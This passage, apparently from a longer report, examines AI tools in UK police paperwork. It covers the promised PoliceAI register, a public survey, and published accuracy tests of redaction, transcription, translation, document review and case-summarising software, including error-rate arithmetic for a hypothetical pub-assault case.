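A public register could answer many of these questions. When PoliceAI launched in June, the Home Office promised a first version "by the autumn". The NPCC also expected it in the autumn, and in August the College still listed the register among PoliceAI's functions. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a published version, so nobody can yet see which forces have supplied entries. On a generous reading, PoliceAI could still meet the deadline by publishing before autumn ends on 21 December.

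Each entry is to include details of testing, governance checks and safeguards for using the AI, according to Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing*. That would be a considerable improvement on the practice bank, where the only information about a tool can be "evaluated locally". The entries' usefulness will depend largely on how specific they are. A defence lawyer would learn almost nothing from "tested before deployment" but would find it useful to know how many errors the AI made in, for example, 500 summaries of real statements.

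It is also unclear how much paperwork software the register will cover. Digital Watch describes it as a register of AI *models* used in *operational* policing, while the Home Office refers to AI *tools* used across policing. Since most products rely on the same few models, a list of models would be short and wouldn't show how the products differ. A force might also not regard redaction or transcription as operational. A tool that drafts disclosure schedules ought to count, because a mistake there can affect a trial.

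Forces will be able to leave information out of the register, which the government expects to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law. Statewatch points out that these could remove information to protect investigations, commercial interests or national security. The commercial exemption probably matters most for paperwork tools, because suppliers have an interest in keeping their error rates private and few details of a redaction tool would help a criminal.

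Under the Freedom of Information Act, an authority that relies on these exemptions must weigh them against the public interest, and anyone whose request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner. A register that does not mark its omissions offers less protection, because readers will not know there is anything to ask for. Statewatch also doubts that completing the register will be compulsory.

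Even a complete register would not show how police used AI in a particular case. The man accused of the assault could learn that the force uses a certain transcription tool and how well it did in tests, but not whether an officer used it on his interview or whether anyone compared the transcript with the recording. The force would need to record those details in his case file.

### What the public thinks

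The government's factsheet refers to a survey of more than 10,000 people that CENTRIC carried out in October 2025. CENTRIC, which is also helping to build the register, does not appear to have published the questions, how it chose respondents or the full results. The survey is therefore not a good basis for judging whether people are more relaxed about AI in police paperwork than about AI surveillance.

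The size of the survey does not make up for this. A random sample of 10,000 would have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, small enough to compare fairly small groups. But if the people who answered were unusually interested in technology or unusually trusting of the police, a larger sample would reduce the margin of error without correcting that bias. The wording matters at least as much, because somebody who supports "AI to help police protect children" has not necessarily agreed to a language model summarising their witness statement.

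CENTRIC is also not a neutral pollster, since it works with PoliceAI, though it has raised concerns about the technology. Its *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) warns that without safeguards there is a significant risk of mission creep, in which police gradually use a tool for more than its original purpose. Publishing the survey in full would let other researchers check whether the questions were fair.

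A good survey would also ask about different kinds of paperwork separately. People might reasonably accept software that masks their address before a file goes to the CPS, because it protects them and an officer can see what it has masked. The victim in the pub case might feel differently about software that reads a week of messages on his phone, although the police would call both uses administrative. His phone contains private conversations with people who have nothing to do with the assault, and searching those conversations could feel a lot like surveillance.

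## Redaction and transcription: how the tools work and how accurate they are in tests

Software that masks addresses or types up an interview is easier to test than software that summarises a case, because researchers can count the addresses it missed and the words it got wrong. Researchers have published many accuracy tests in the past two years, but very few used British police files or recordings.

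### How redaction software works

In the pub assault case, the software first extracts the text from the incident log, the crime report and the phone download. If a page is a scan, the software has to recognise the printed characters and may miss a smudged postcode.

Next it looks for personal details. Fixed pattern rules can find postcodes, phone numbers and dates of birth because these follow regular formats. Names don't, so the software needs a model trained to recognise them from the surrounding words. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares designs that use either method or both, with an extra rule for names already known, such as those on the witness list in the pub case. Alternatively, the force can tell a large language model in ordinary words what to mask, and the model can use context to distinguish a witness called Grace from a street with "Grace" in its name.

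The software then highlights the masks it proposes, and the officer accepts them, rejects them or adds her own. When she exports the redacted copy, the software should delete the text under each mask, because otherwise a reader could copy the hidden text.

For video, the software searches each frame for faces, number plates and screens, and a tracker links the detections between frames so that the blur follows a person who turns her head. At 25 frames a second, a bystander in shot for ten seconds appears in 250 frames. A single unblurred frame may be enough to identify her, since anyone can pause the video. The officer also has to tell the software whom to leave visible, such as the suspect.

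The Accelerated Capability Environment's *Creating a 60% efficiency boost for policing*, a case study of work for the Home Office, reports an average of nine hours of redaction for about an hour of footage. Thames Valley's rule of thumb is a sixth of that, perhaps because much of the footage in an ordinary file needs little masking. The project looked at six commercial products and found a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The case study gives no error rates, and the 60% in its title is a forecast.

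To redact audio, the software usually transcribes the recording, finds the names in the transcript and mutes the recording at those moments. Any name it mishears therefore stays audible, and names are a weak point of speech recognition. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognition on spoken banking questions. The name of one common UK retailer came out correctly in only 56.3% of 2,703 utterances and was missing altogether in 24.4%.

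### The two errors and what they cost

Redaction tools can miss details that need masking or mask text that doesn't. Recall is the share of details needing masking that the tool finds, and precision is the share of its masks that were needed.

A detail the software fails to mask can do serious harm. If a witness's new address reaches the prosecutor and then the defence, the man she gave a statement against may learn where she lives, and that can't be undone. An unnecessary mask is easier to undo because the police still have the original, but somebody has to notice it first. If the software masks the victim's messages threatening the suspect, the prosecutor may not realise that they support a claim of self-defence.

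It therefore makes sense to set a tool to mask too much and let the officer remove the unnecessary masks. But checking the masks takes time, and an officer who has to reject hundreds of them may start accepting them without looking.

Even a tool with very high recall can still be likely to miss something across a whole file. If a tool finds each detail with a probability of 0.99 and the file holds 200 details, it will miss two on average. If the misses are independent, the chance that it finds all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 87%.

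If the officer checking the tool's output catches 90% of the details it missed, each detail has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past both. The chance that at least one of 200 details does is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

| Share of the tool's misses that the officer catches | Chance that at least one of 200 details gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |

In practice the misses will be correlated. A phone download repeats the same names, and a tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time. If the file held 20 details that each appeared ten times, and the tool found either all ten copies of a detail or none, the chance of missing at least one detail would be only 18%, but each missed detail would leave ten copies in the file. The officer would have ten chances to notice it, but a nickname that confused the tool may confuse her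 as well.

### How well language models find personal data

A tool with a recall of 0.99 would be better than any in the recent published tests. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that combines pattern rules with name recognition, found 7% of the most sensitive details, which include dates of birth, health information and criminal offences. Two large language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%.

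At 77%, a file with 200 such details would still show 46 of them. Results would probably be better for police files in English, because models have had less training text in many of the test languages. The scoring also required the right label, so a tool that found a date of birth but labelled it as another kind of date would get no credit, even though masking it would have hidden it just as well. Newer models may also do better, but they would need to improve a great deal to reach 0.99.

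In the benchmark, Presidio found 2% of partial details, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while the two language models found 78% and 84%. People often write this way in text messages, so a force that relies mainly on pattern rules is likely to miss such details in phone downloads.

*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 documents closer to real paperwork, including emails and medical, legal and government papers. It scored each model from 0 to 1, giving credit for masking details that clearly had to be removed and deducting points for unnecessary masking. The strongest language models averaged 0.71. On 48 of the documents, they averaged 0.81, slightly above the human comparison group's 0.77.

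The human score uses the most common choice among 85 participants for each character, so it does not describe a typical person working alone. Individually, the participants masked 89.4% of the details that clearly needed redacting. At that rate, a file with 200 such details would still have about 21 visible. The participants were ordinary people, and trained officers might do better.

When the need to mask a detail depended on context, the participants masked 47.7% of the details, but some masked nearly all and others hardly any. Police redaction has the same difficulty, and more capable models alone would not solve it while police and prosecutors still disagree about how much to mask. Accelerated Capability Environment staff also concluded that forces needed clearer and more consistent policy on redaction.

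A reader may also be able to work out redacted information from the text that remains. If the phone download describes someone as "the barman whose brother runs the garage", removing his name does little to protect him. *RedacBench* (2026) tests whether sensitive information can still be inferred after redaction. More advanced models and methods protected it better, but often made the document much less useful.

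Suppliers and forces tend to publish a single accuracy figure. The College of Policing's entry for Bedfordshire's tool, for example, gives 92% accuracy but no separate figure for missed details. Without recall, the share of details needing redaction that the tool finds, nobody can work out how many it would be likely to miss in a file with 200 of them.

### From a recording to a transcript

Transcription software often begins by detecting which parts of a recording contain speech, and it may discard the rest. It then converts the sound into a chart of frequencies over time, from which a model predicts the words. Whisper, a free OpenAI model used in many of the tests, generates text piece by piece, using both the sound and the words it has already written. This helps it distinguish words that sound alike, but it also means an unclear phrase can come out as a fluent guess.

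Other software separates the speakers by grouping stretches of speech with a similar voice. A mistake in the pub suspect's interview could put the officer's question "You hit him first?" under the suspect's name. Software also adds the punctuation, and if it left out the question mark too, the line would look like a confession.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) point out in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* that most transcription tools censor swear words automatically, whereas a witness statement should give an offender's words in full. Somebody should compare the finished transcript with the recording.

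The settings around a transcription model can matter as much as the model itself. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper on messages that one speaker had whispered. It got 10.1% of the words wrong when it received all the sound, and 51.4% when a separate detector first removed sound it classified as silence. Such a detector could discard half the account of a frightened witness who speaks very quietly.

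### What word error rate measures

Researchers mostly report the word error rate, which compares a transcript with a careful human one:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a suspect says, "I did not hit him first, he came at me with a glass." That is 13 words. If the software leaves out "not", the transcript has one error and a word error rate of 1/13, or 7.7%, but the suspect now appears to admit hitting the victim first, which could badly damage his claim of self-defence. If the software instead writes "he come at me with the glass", the two errors double the rate to 15.4% but hardly change the meaning.

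In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, a submission to a House of Lords committee, Lauren Harrington gives "I did not do it" as an example of the same danger. Harrington, who studies police transcripts at the University of York, is more worried about errors that make sense than about obvious nonsense. In one of her experiments, a speaker began "He does a cooki-" and corrected himself, but the software wrote "He does a cookie", which makes sense but is not what he said.

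In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley measured how common such errors are. They used a version of Whisper to transcribe five-minute recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who speak Punjabi English. The word error rate was 10.3%. About 60% of the errors were substitutions of one word for another, and 32.4% of these substitutions changed the meaning considerably but still made sense in context.

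Multiplying the three figures gives about 2%, or one word in 50. If the pub suspect speaks 3,000 words in his interview, the transcript would contain about 60 plausible errors that change the meaning. Most would concern things that don't matter to the case. But the test recordings were of men giving ordinary interviews, with only one voice in each. A police interview with a solicitor interrupting would probably be harder to transcribe.

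### Accents, dialects and noise

Haq and colleagues, who work at the bank NatWest, provide the most direct recent comparison of how accurately speech recognition handles British accents. Ninety people read short banking questions in a quiet setting, and the researchers ran the recordings through 11 speech recognition configurations, with and without artificial noise. In ten of the 11, error rates for the best and worst accent groups differed by no more than 3.3 percentage points. People with non-British accents were transcribed about as accurately as the others. Noise had a much larger effect, raising the average error rate from 6.0% on clean recordings to 20.0% with other people talking and 28.6% in the hardest condition.

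The eleventh configuration had an error rate of 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. It used the same model as the configuration that did best overall, but processed the sound in one-second chunks. When the model processed whole recordings, the error rate for Scottish speakers was 11.4%. A national test of a model could therefore miss a serious accent problem that appears only in one supplier's product.

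Reading a question aloud tests pronunciation but not dialect words, local grammar or the way people interrupt themselves. Error rates are much higher for real conversation. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on calls to a Scottish advice charity and a Scottish housing association. In *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, Serditova and Tang (2026) chose the best of four systems for recordings of 83 people from the Newcastle area, and it still got almost a third of the words wrong. Pronunciation caused most of the dialect errors, and the system did worse with men and with the youngest and oldest speakers.

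Neither test isolates the effect of accent, because neither includes southern English speakers in the same kind of conversation. Torgbi and colleagues also found that some of the differences counted as errors were only matters of style, such as how to write a time. Training Whisper on about 47 hours of the charity's own calls cut the error rate from 33.6% to 24.0%. A police force has plenty of recorded interviews and could do the same if it could lawfully use them for training.

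The recordings that most resemble body-worn video come from the United States. In *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, Senthil and Fokoué (2026) used camera footage from public broadcasts to train and test Whisper-base, a much smaller model than the large Whisper in the other tests. Error rates ranged from 38% at simple traffic stops to 79% at crash scenes, but the test had only six recordings. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) similarly reports good transcripts of routine stops, but repeated phrases and missing details in chaotic scenes.

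Police radio is also difficult to transcribe. *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (Chaparala, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the large Whisper model and a newer model on radio traffic from Baltimore and Chicago. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (Molloy, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of recordings and found that errors systematically affected operationally important terms.

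| Recording | System | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages read in a quiet room by one speaker | 11 current systems | 6.9–13.6% | Mansoor and colleagues |
| Interviews with Punjabi-English speakers | A version of Whisper | 10.3% | Harrington and colleagues |
| Scottish housing calls | Whisper large-v3 | 22.2% | Torgbi and colleagues |
| Scottish advice calls | Whisper large-v3 | 33.6% | Torgbi and colleagues |
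| Newcastle conversation | Rev AI | 32.0% | Serditova and Tang |
| US police radio | Whisper large-v3 and Qwen3-ASR | 34–44% | Chaparala and colleagues |
| US body-worn video | Whisper-base | 62%, or 37% after training | Senthil and Fokoué |

These rates are only roughly comparable. For example, Mansoor and colleagues counted "seven" for "7" as an error, while Chaparala and colleagues converted numbers to a common form before counting errors.

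Whisper large-v3 dates from 2023, so some of the worst results may be out of date. But when Mansoor and colleagues tested 11 systems in October and November 2026, its error rate on quiet English was 8.3%, close to the best system's 6.9% and lower than those of several newer systems. The systems differed more on whispered speech, where the best had an error rate of 5.0% and some commercial services had rates above 30%. Two services with nearly identical error rates on quiet English, 7.3% and 7.4%, had rates of 8.8% and 34.7% on whispers, so a police force that compared only their quiet English results would miss the difference.

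None of these tests ran the newest commercial systems on British body-worn video. Harrington advises extreme caution with such footage because the important speech is often far from the microphone. Her evidence also describes how commercial systems transcribed a phone recording of a conversation in a noisy pub. One turned "onion bhaji" into "Nicki Minaj", and another turned "dragon curry" into "drug coverage". The first mistake is too silly to do harm, but an investigator could take the second seriously.

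### Words that nobody said

Speech recognition can also hallucinate, producing words when nobody has spoken. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings of everyday sounds without speech. The model produced text for 44% of the clips in one collection and 76% in another. The invented text is typically short acknowledgements, repeated fragments and phrases like those at the end of subtitled videos.

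Newer kinds of model can make the same mistake. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives an example in which models were asked what the speaker says in a recording of white noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie." Only one of the 11 models whose answers the paper lists correctly described the white noise. This is a single example, and the models are no longer current, but the invented sentence would be plausible in a witness's account.

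These tests use recordings with no speech, so their rates are much higher than a force should expect from an interview. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala cite a better guide, a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues. In that study, about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained invented content, and some 38% of that content was potentially harmful or misleading. Invention was more common in recordings with long pauses, which are frequent in "no comment" interviews and in footage from a camera left running in a parked car.

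Developers can reduce the problem. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala altered Whisper's internal calculations when it seemed likely that nobody was speaking, which cut the 44% to 8%. But the change also raised the error rate on real speech by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points across the versions of Whisper they tested, and the software rejected up to 10% of genuine speech clips as silence. For evidence, it would be safer to keep the doubtful passages and flag them for a person to listen to, as the researchers suggest.

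### Translation

Translation software usually works on a transcript, so it repeats the transcript's errors and may add its own. Suppose one of the witnesses in the pub speaks Polish. "Nie, on zaczął" means "No, he started it", while "Nie on zaczął" means "It wasn't him who started it". The only difference is a comma, which the speech recogniser has to infer from a short pause. If the comma is wrong, even a perfect translator will reverse the witness's meaning.

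An interview with an interpreter is harder still to transcribe because it switches between languages. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in two languages to make 400 recordings. With only English selected, three of the systems lost the non-English part in 86–99% of the recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to 33–46%, so much of the loss came from a setting that an officer could easily overlook.

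Much less is known about the accuracy of translated police evidence than about that of English transcripts. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that transcription and translation tools still routinely make mistakes that can change the meaning of a sentence, and that accents and crying can make these mistakes worse. It gives no error rates. An officer who speaks only English can check an English transcript against the recording but not a Polish translation, so an important statement would still need a human translator.

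### Whether officers catch the errors

Everyone who recommends these tools for evidence expects a person to check the output. Harrington's group tested how well people do this by asking them to correct an automatic transcript. In one place the speaker said "But yeah, no" and the software wrote "Yeah I know", which turns a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40% of participants corrected it. Harrington attributes such failures to priming, in which reading a phrase makes people more likely to hear it.

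If officers caught 40% of the 60 plausible errors in the pub suspect's interview, 36 would remain. The 40% comes from a single phrase, so this is a very crude estimate, but it suggests a quick read of the transcript would not be enough.

Chaparala and colleagues found that the models' own confidence scores failed to separate good transcripts of police radio from bad ones, so an officer could not rely on the scores to find the doubtful passages instead of checking everything. A second language model that judged whether each transcript was plausible did better, but this check would still miss an error that made sense.

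Human transcripts also contain mistakes. In one example from Harrington's evidence, police believed that the people in a recording were discussing weights of drugs, but an independent expert found that they were talking about how much they could lift at the gym. Software may have an advantage here because it is not given the officer's theory of the case. A fair test would compare software transcripts checked by an officer with the transcripts that police staff produce now, using the same recordings.

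Most of the speech tests assess the software's text before an officer has checked it. In a police station, the result also depends on whether the officer has headphones and a quiet room, and on how many other files are waiting. An officer who listens to the whole of a 40-minute interview while reading the text saves only the typing, while one who skims it from memory saves more time but will miss more errors. The tests cannot show which of these officers do in practice. The College of Policing's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* gives forces practical guidance on testing AI but introduces no new obligations, so it does not by itself require them to find out.

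Asking the person who spoke to check the transcript might help catch errors. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* explains that the recording is the actual evidence of an interview, although in practice people work from the transcript. In Norway, police should read the interview report back to the suspect for his approval. The man in the pub case may not notice a wrong street name, but he has good reason to notice a missing "not", because it would reverse the meaning of what he said.

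## Reviewing, summarising and drafting case material: how the tools work and how accurate they are in tests

Judging a review or a summary is harder than counting the mistakes in a transcript, because two careful officers can disagree about which messages matter. Official announcements tend to group four jobs together, but software that does one of them well may be poor at another.

| Job | What goes in | What the software does | What comes out | Who decides |
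|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and ranking | Documents, messages or footage, with examples or a description of what matters | Scores each item | A ranked list | An officer decides what is relevant |
| Summarising | Statements, interviews and logs | Writes a shorter account | A summary, ideally with links to the sources | An officer approves or corrects it |
| Drafting or checking a case file | An interview or the police record of the case | Writes a statement or form, or looks for gaps | A draft, or a list of missing points | An officer approves it, and a witness signs any statement |
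| Writing a disclosure schedule | Unused material | Describes each item | A draft schedule | An officer certifies it, and a prosecutor decides what the defence receives |

In the pub assault, a search tool might move the victim's threats to the top of a list of several thousand messages. A summarising tool might condense the four witness statements into a page for the prosecutor. Neither result would show that software could describe the phone download properly on a disclosure schedule.

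### Searching and ranking documents

Lawyers have used ranking software, known as technology-assisted review, in large civil cases for more than a decade. It suits fraud investigations, which involve over four million documents on average, according to the Home Office. Computer Weekly's *Home Office proposes AI tooling to accelerate digital disclosure* reports a figure of 48 million for the largest case at the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery.

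Reviewers first read a sample of the documents and label each one relevant or irrelevant. A model learns from these labels which words and phrases distinguish the two groups, then scores every remaining document. The reviewers read down from the highest score, and in some versions the model learns from each new decision and reorders the rest. They stop when relevant documents have become rare. Finally, they read a random sample of the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones they missed.

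Suppose an investigation has 1,000,000 documents, 10,000 of them relevant, and the tool has a recall of 90%. It finds 9,000 relevant documents and misses 1,000. How much the reviewers have to read depends on the tool's precision, the share of flagged documents that are relevant. The hours below assume reviewers spend a minute on each document.

| Precision | Flagged documents to read | Hours of reading |
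|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11,250 | 188 |
| 50% | 18,000 | 300 |
| 28.6% | About 31,500 | 525 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 1,500 |

Reading all one million documents would take almost 16,700 hours, so even the tool with 10% precision would remove about 90% of the reading. But a force that is short of time may be tempted to have the tool flag fewer documents, which usually improves precision and lowers recall.

The final sample is only weak evidence that few relevant documents were missed. At a precision of 28.6%, the reviewers leave about 970,000 documents unread, of which the 1,000 missed documents make up roughly one in 970. A random sample of 1,000 unread documents would have a 36% chance of containing none of them. If the reviewers found none, the result would still be statistically consistent with up to about 2,900 missed documents, which would mean a recall of 76%. They would have to read many thousands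 of documents, nearly all irrelevant, to get a much better estimate.

Human reviewers also miss relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a test by the law firm Redgrave on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. Junior lawyers labelled every document, and an expert independently judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. The lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, so their recall was about 66%. At that rate, a team that read all 1,000,000 documents in the example would miss 3,400 of the 10,000 relevant ones.

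Redgrave had reported that a generative AI tool, which labels documents by following written instructions, clearly outperformed an older ranking tool, with 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision against 64.4% and 39.2%. Cormack and Grossman show that the comparison was unfair, because the older tool got credit only for documents that the junior lawyers had also accepted, while nobody had filtered the generative tool's choices. With the lawyers' filter applied to both, recall was 59.5% for the generative tool and 64% for the older one. Without it, recall was 88% and 97%, but the older tool selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents to reach that level, so it barely narrowed the search.

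A cheaper method, which learned from 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels, performed about as well as the generative tool. Cormack and Grossman devised that method, so they have some interest in the result. The test also covers only one case, and the expert's sample contained 73 relevant documents, so the generative tool's true recall could be anywhere from about 78% to 94%. Still, the result is a good reason for forces to compare any new language model with older software before paying for it.

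It also shows that a human check after the software can lower recall. If reviewers like these junior lawyers checked the 9,000 relevant documents that the tool found in the example and rejected 34% of them, about 5,900 would remain. Some of those rejections might be correct, since experts also make mistakes. In earlier research that Cormack and Grossman cite, one expert judged the same documents twice, and the documents he called relevant both times were only 60% to 81% of those he called relevant at least once.

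Police disclosure adds a difficulty that the Redgrave test did not measure. Reviewers in civil litigation usually look for documents on topics the other side has specified, but police have to look for anything that might help a defence the suspect may not have explained yet. If the people labelling the first sample have not thought of self-defence, the model may learn to rank messages about it near the bottom.

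A few of the missed documents may also matter far more than the rest. Suppose only five documents in the collection would seriously help the defence. If the tool has a 10% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, it has a 41% chance of missing at least one.

An imperfect search can still be better than no search. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of searching a huge volume of video for a person on a bicycle. The software may miss some relevant frames, but if nobody has several weeks to watch the footage, the police would find none without it.

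The SFO has several years' experience of this kind of software. In its investigation of Rolls-Royce, it tried one product on about 30 million documents to find communications protected by legal privilege, according to Legal Futures' *Bad news for barristers*. More recently, it used machine-assisted review for disclosure in a live case. Nick Ephgrave, then the director, told the Law Gazette that this was 40% quicker than human review, "with no loss of accuracy". Outsiders would need the recall and precision figures to judge that claim. The SFO's latest annual report gives few details of how it uses the technology, according to HSF Kramer's *The SFO publishes its 2025-26 annual report*.

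An older SFO search system shows how a fault can go unnoticed for years. A search that misses a document normally produces no error message, so the user sees only a shorter list. The SFO had to recheck 66 past cases that ended in convictions, according to ACEDS's *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's E-Discovery Review*. The concern was about punctuation, according to BCL Solicitors' *Punctuation issues leave question mark over historic SFO convictions*. The SFO finished this review in March 2026 and found nothing that cast doubt on a conviction, but it is still reviewing about 20 cases because of another problem.

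Language models can also search for meaning when keywords would fail. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *2024/2025 Police STAR Fund*, a round-up of innovation projects, describes a tool that West Mercia Police tried on real chat logs. It looks for language patterns associated with online grooming, which an offender can use without writing any obviously suspicious word. The round-up does not report the tool's recall or precision. The developers had used a small model to show that the idea was feasible and thought larger ones would be better for real use, according to the Police STAR Fund's *Revolutionising digital forensics child sexual exploitation workflows through linguistics AI technology*.

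### How a language model summarises a file

A language model writes a summary piece by piece, choosing each piece based on its instructions, the case material and what it has already written. If the file is short enough, the software can give the model all of it. For a longer file, the software may have the model summarise each part and then summarise those summaries. Anything the model leaves out of the first summaries will be missing from the final one.

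The other common method is retrieval. The software divides the file into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. When an officer asks a question, the software turns the question into numbers too and finds the passages with the most similar numbers. It gives these passages to the model, which writes an answer and cites them.

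Calder and colleagues explain that retrieval reduces invention but does not prevent it, because the search can fail or the model can misuse what it receives. If the officer asks whether the victim threatened the suspect, the search may easily find "I'll kill you". It may not find "See you Friday, bring a mate", which could also be a threat given the earlier messages, and the model would then answer without having seen it.

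A record of each step would help investigators find where such a failure happened. Counter Terrorism Policing helped develop Amulet, a government system that lets analysts question several datasets in ordinary language and shows how it reached each answer. Police STAR Fund's *Transparent large language model pipeline* describes how the system works but gives no accuracy figures.

Links to the source make a summary quicker to check, although the linked passage may support only part of a claim. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype for the transcripts of sworn evidence that American lawyers take before a civil trial. The nine transcripts they used averaged about 3,760 lines.

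The prototype lists the facts in a transcript with their page and line numbers, and marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary. It also checks the citations. In one example, the summary mentioned a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited passage supported only the amount. Someone who clicked the link and saw "$10 million" might well have missed the error. Farzi and colleagues do not report how often the prototype is right, and its list of facts could have gaps.

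Summaries are harder to score than transcripts because there is no single correct version. Some researchers use ROUGE, which automatically measures how much of a human-written summary reappears in the software's version. Like the word error rate, it counts a missing "not" the same as any other missing word.

In November 2025, the NPCC, the Home Office and PROBabLE Futures held a workshop where participants tried language models on police tasks, including summarising body-worn video and briefing an officer who takes over a case. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants strongly preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished account of the footage. One participant argued that people read more into a narrative than into a plain list. The brief is mainly about how forces should test these models, and it recommends using data from real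 police systems because invented files may be too clean.

### Invented facts and missing facts

The clearest British examples of invented facts come from Hertfordshire Constabulary, which tried a tool called ADA on video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. ADA transcribed each interview and drafted a witness statement from it in two or three minutes. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird quote examples from the developers' error log. One draft described a woman's height and hair colour, although the witness had mentioned neither. Another gave the time of a threat as about 18:00, although nobody had mentioned a time.

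A third draft added that the weather was clear and that there were "no obstructions to my view", though the witness had said neither. The software probably added these details because police statements often cover visibility, which affects how far a court can rely on what a witness saw. The additions would make the witness seem more reliable. Such inventions became rarer as the developers improved ADA, but the evaluation does not give a rate.

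Officers also told Walley and Glasspoole-Bird that the drafts commonly left things out. Medical researchers have measured this problem more carefully, since hospitals use similar software to turn records and conversations into notes. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two doctors reviewed possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and both confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the summaries. They agreed less about individual items, as at least one doctor confirmed 141 of 250 possible omissions but both confirmed only 71.

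An obvious remedy is to have a second AI model check the summary. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 pairs of medical notes in which one note had a single planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the AI checkers gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs, depending on the design. When it was an omission, they did so in 50–63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

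The researchers think the checkers failed because an omission leaves no text to examine. The checkers did better when they had to list the facts in the conversation first and then look for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones.

People may be better than AI checkers at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. But people also leave things out when they write. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes written by clinicians with the conversations behind them and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Their standard was strict, and a short note can reasonably omit some facts, but a fair test of police software would need to apply the same standard to officers' own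 summaries.

Medical notes are only a rough guide to police files, where an omission can be even harder to notice. Suppose a witness in the pub said that the victim raised a glass just before the punch. If the AI summary invents a remark by the suspect, the officer can catch it by searching the statements. But a summary that leaves out the raised glass still reads well, and all its links work. Somebody has to reread the statement with self-defence in mind to notice the gap, while the officer is mainly checking whether the evidence proves an assault.

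The suspect's lawyer would quickly see why the glass matters. If the prosecution relies on that witness, the lawyer will eventually read the statement. But if the missing fact is in the phone download, the lawyer may never see it unless the police or the prosecutor recognises that it could help the defence. The prosecutor may also charge the suspect on a case that looks stronger than it is.

### Drafting and checking the file

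A draft can also be factually accurate and still be a poor witness statement. Officers found that ADA included everyone the victim had mentioned, such as a new partner with no connection to the offence. It sometimes grouped incidents together instead of putting them in order. It also used words the victim had not, including "insidious", which could cause trouble if the victim speaks very differently in court.

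Walley and Glasspoole-Bird compared the language of 14 AI statements with that of eight by officers. The AI statements averaged 3.9 grammatical errors, against 8.8 for the officers' statements, but the AI statements were harder to read. These scores measure style, not the number of factual errors. Only two interviews had both an AI and a human version, so most of the comparison was between statements about different events. The results are for the first version of ADA. For the second, officers asked for a step where they could correct people, places and times before the software wrote anything.

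That step would be particularly useful for chronologies, where a tool can quote every source accurately and still get the order wrong. Phone downloads often give times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is an hour behind British Summer Time. Suppose the punch in the pub came at 22:10 on a summer evening and the victim sent an angry message at 22:40. The download would show the message at 21:40, and a timeline that left the time unconverted would make a reaction to the punch look like a threat sent half an hour before it. An officer who followed the link could miss the error, because the message there also shows 21:40.

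If two officers describe the same arrest and a model improves the writing in both accounts, the results could be nearly identical. Calder and colleagues point out that a defence barrister could use the similarity to suggest that the officers had colluded. Essex Police was testing Draft One, Axon's report-writing tool, on its own officers' material but not on statements by victims or witnesses, according to Essex Data Ethics Committee's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2026).

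The 13 projects in the table of police AI projects included no tool for summarising cases, but South Yorkshire Police has built a prototype. It uses information from the force's records system to produce short and long summaries, a list of people and their roles, and a timeline. It also compares the evidence with the "points to prove", the facts the prosecution must establish for a particular offence, and flags inconsistencies between interviews and other documents. The Police STAR Fund's *AI assistants in policing* explains that the models are open-source and run inside police systems, so sensitive files do not go to an outside company.

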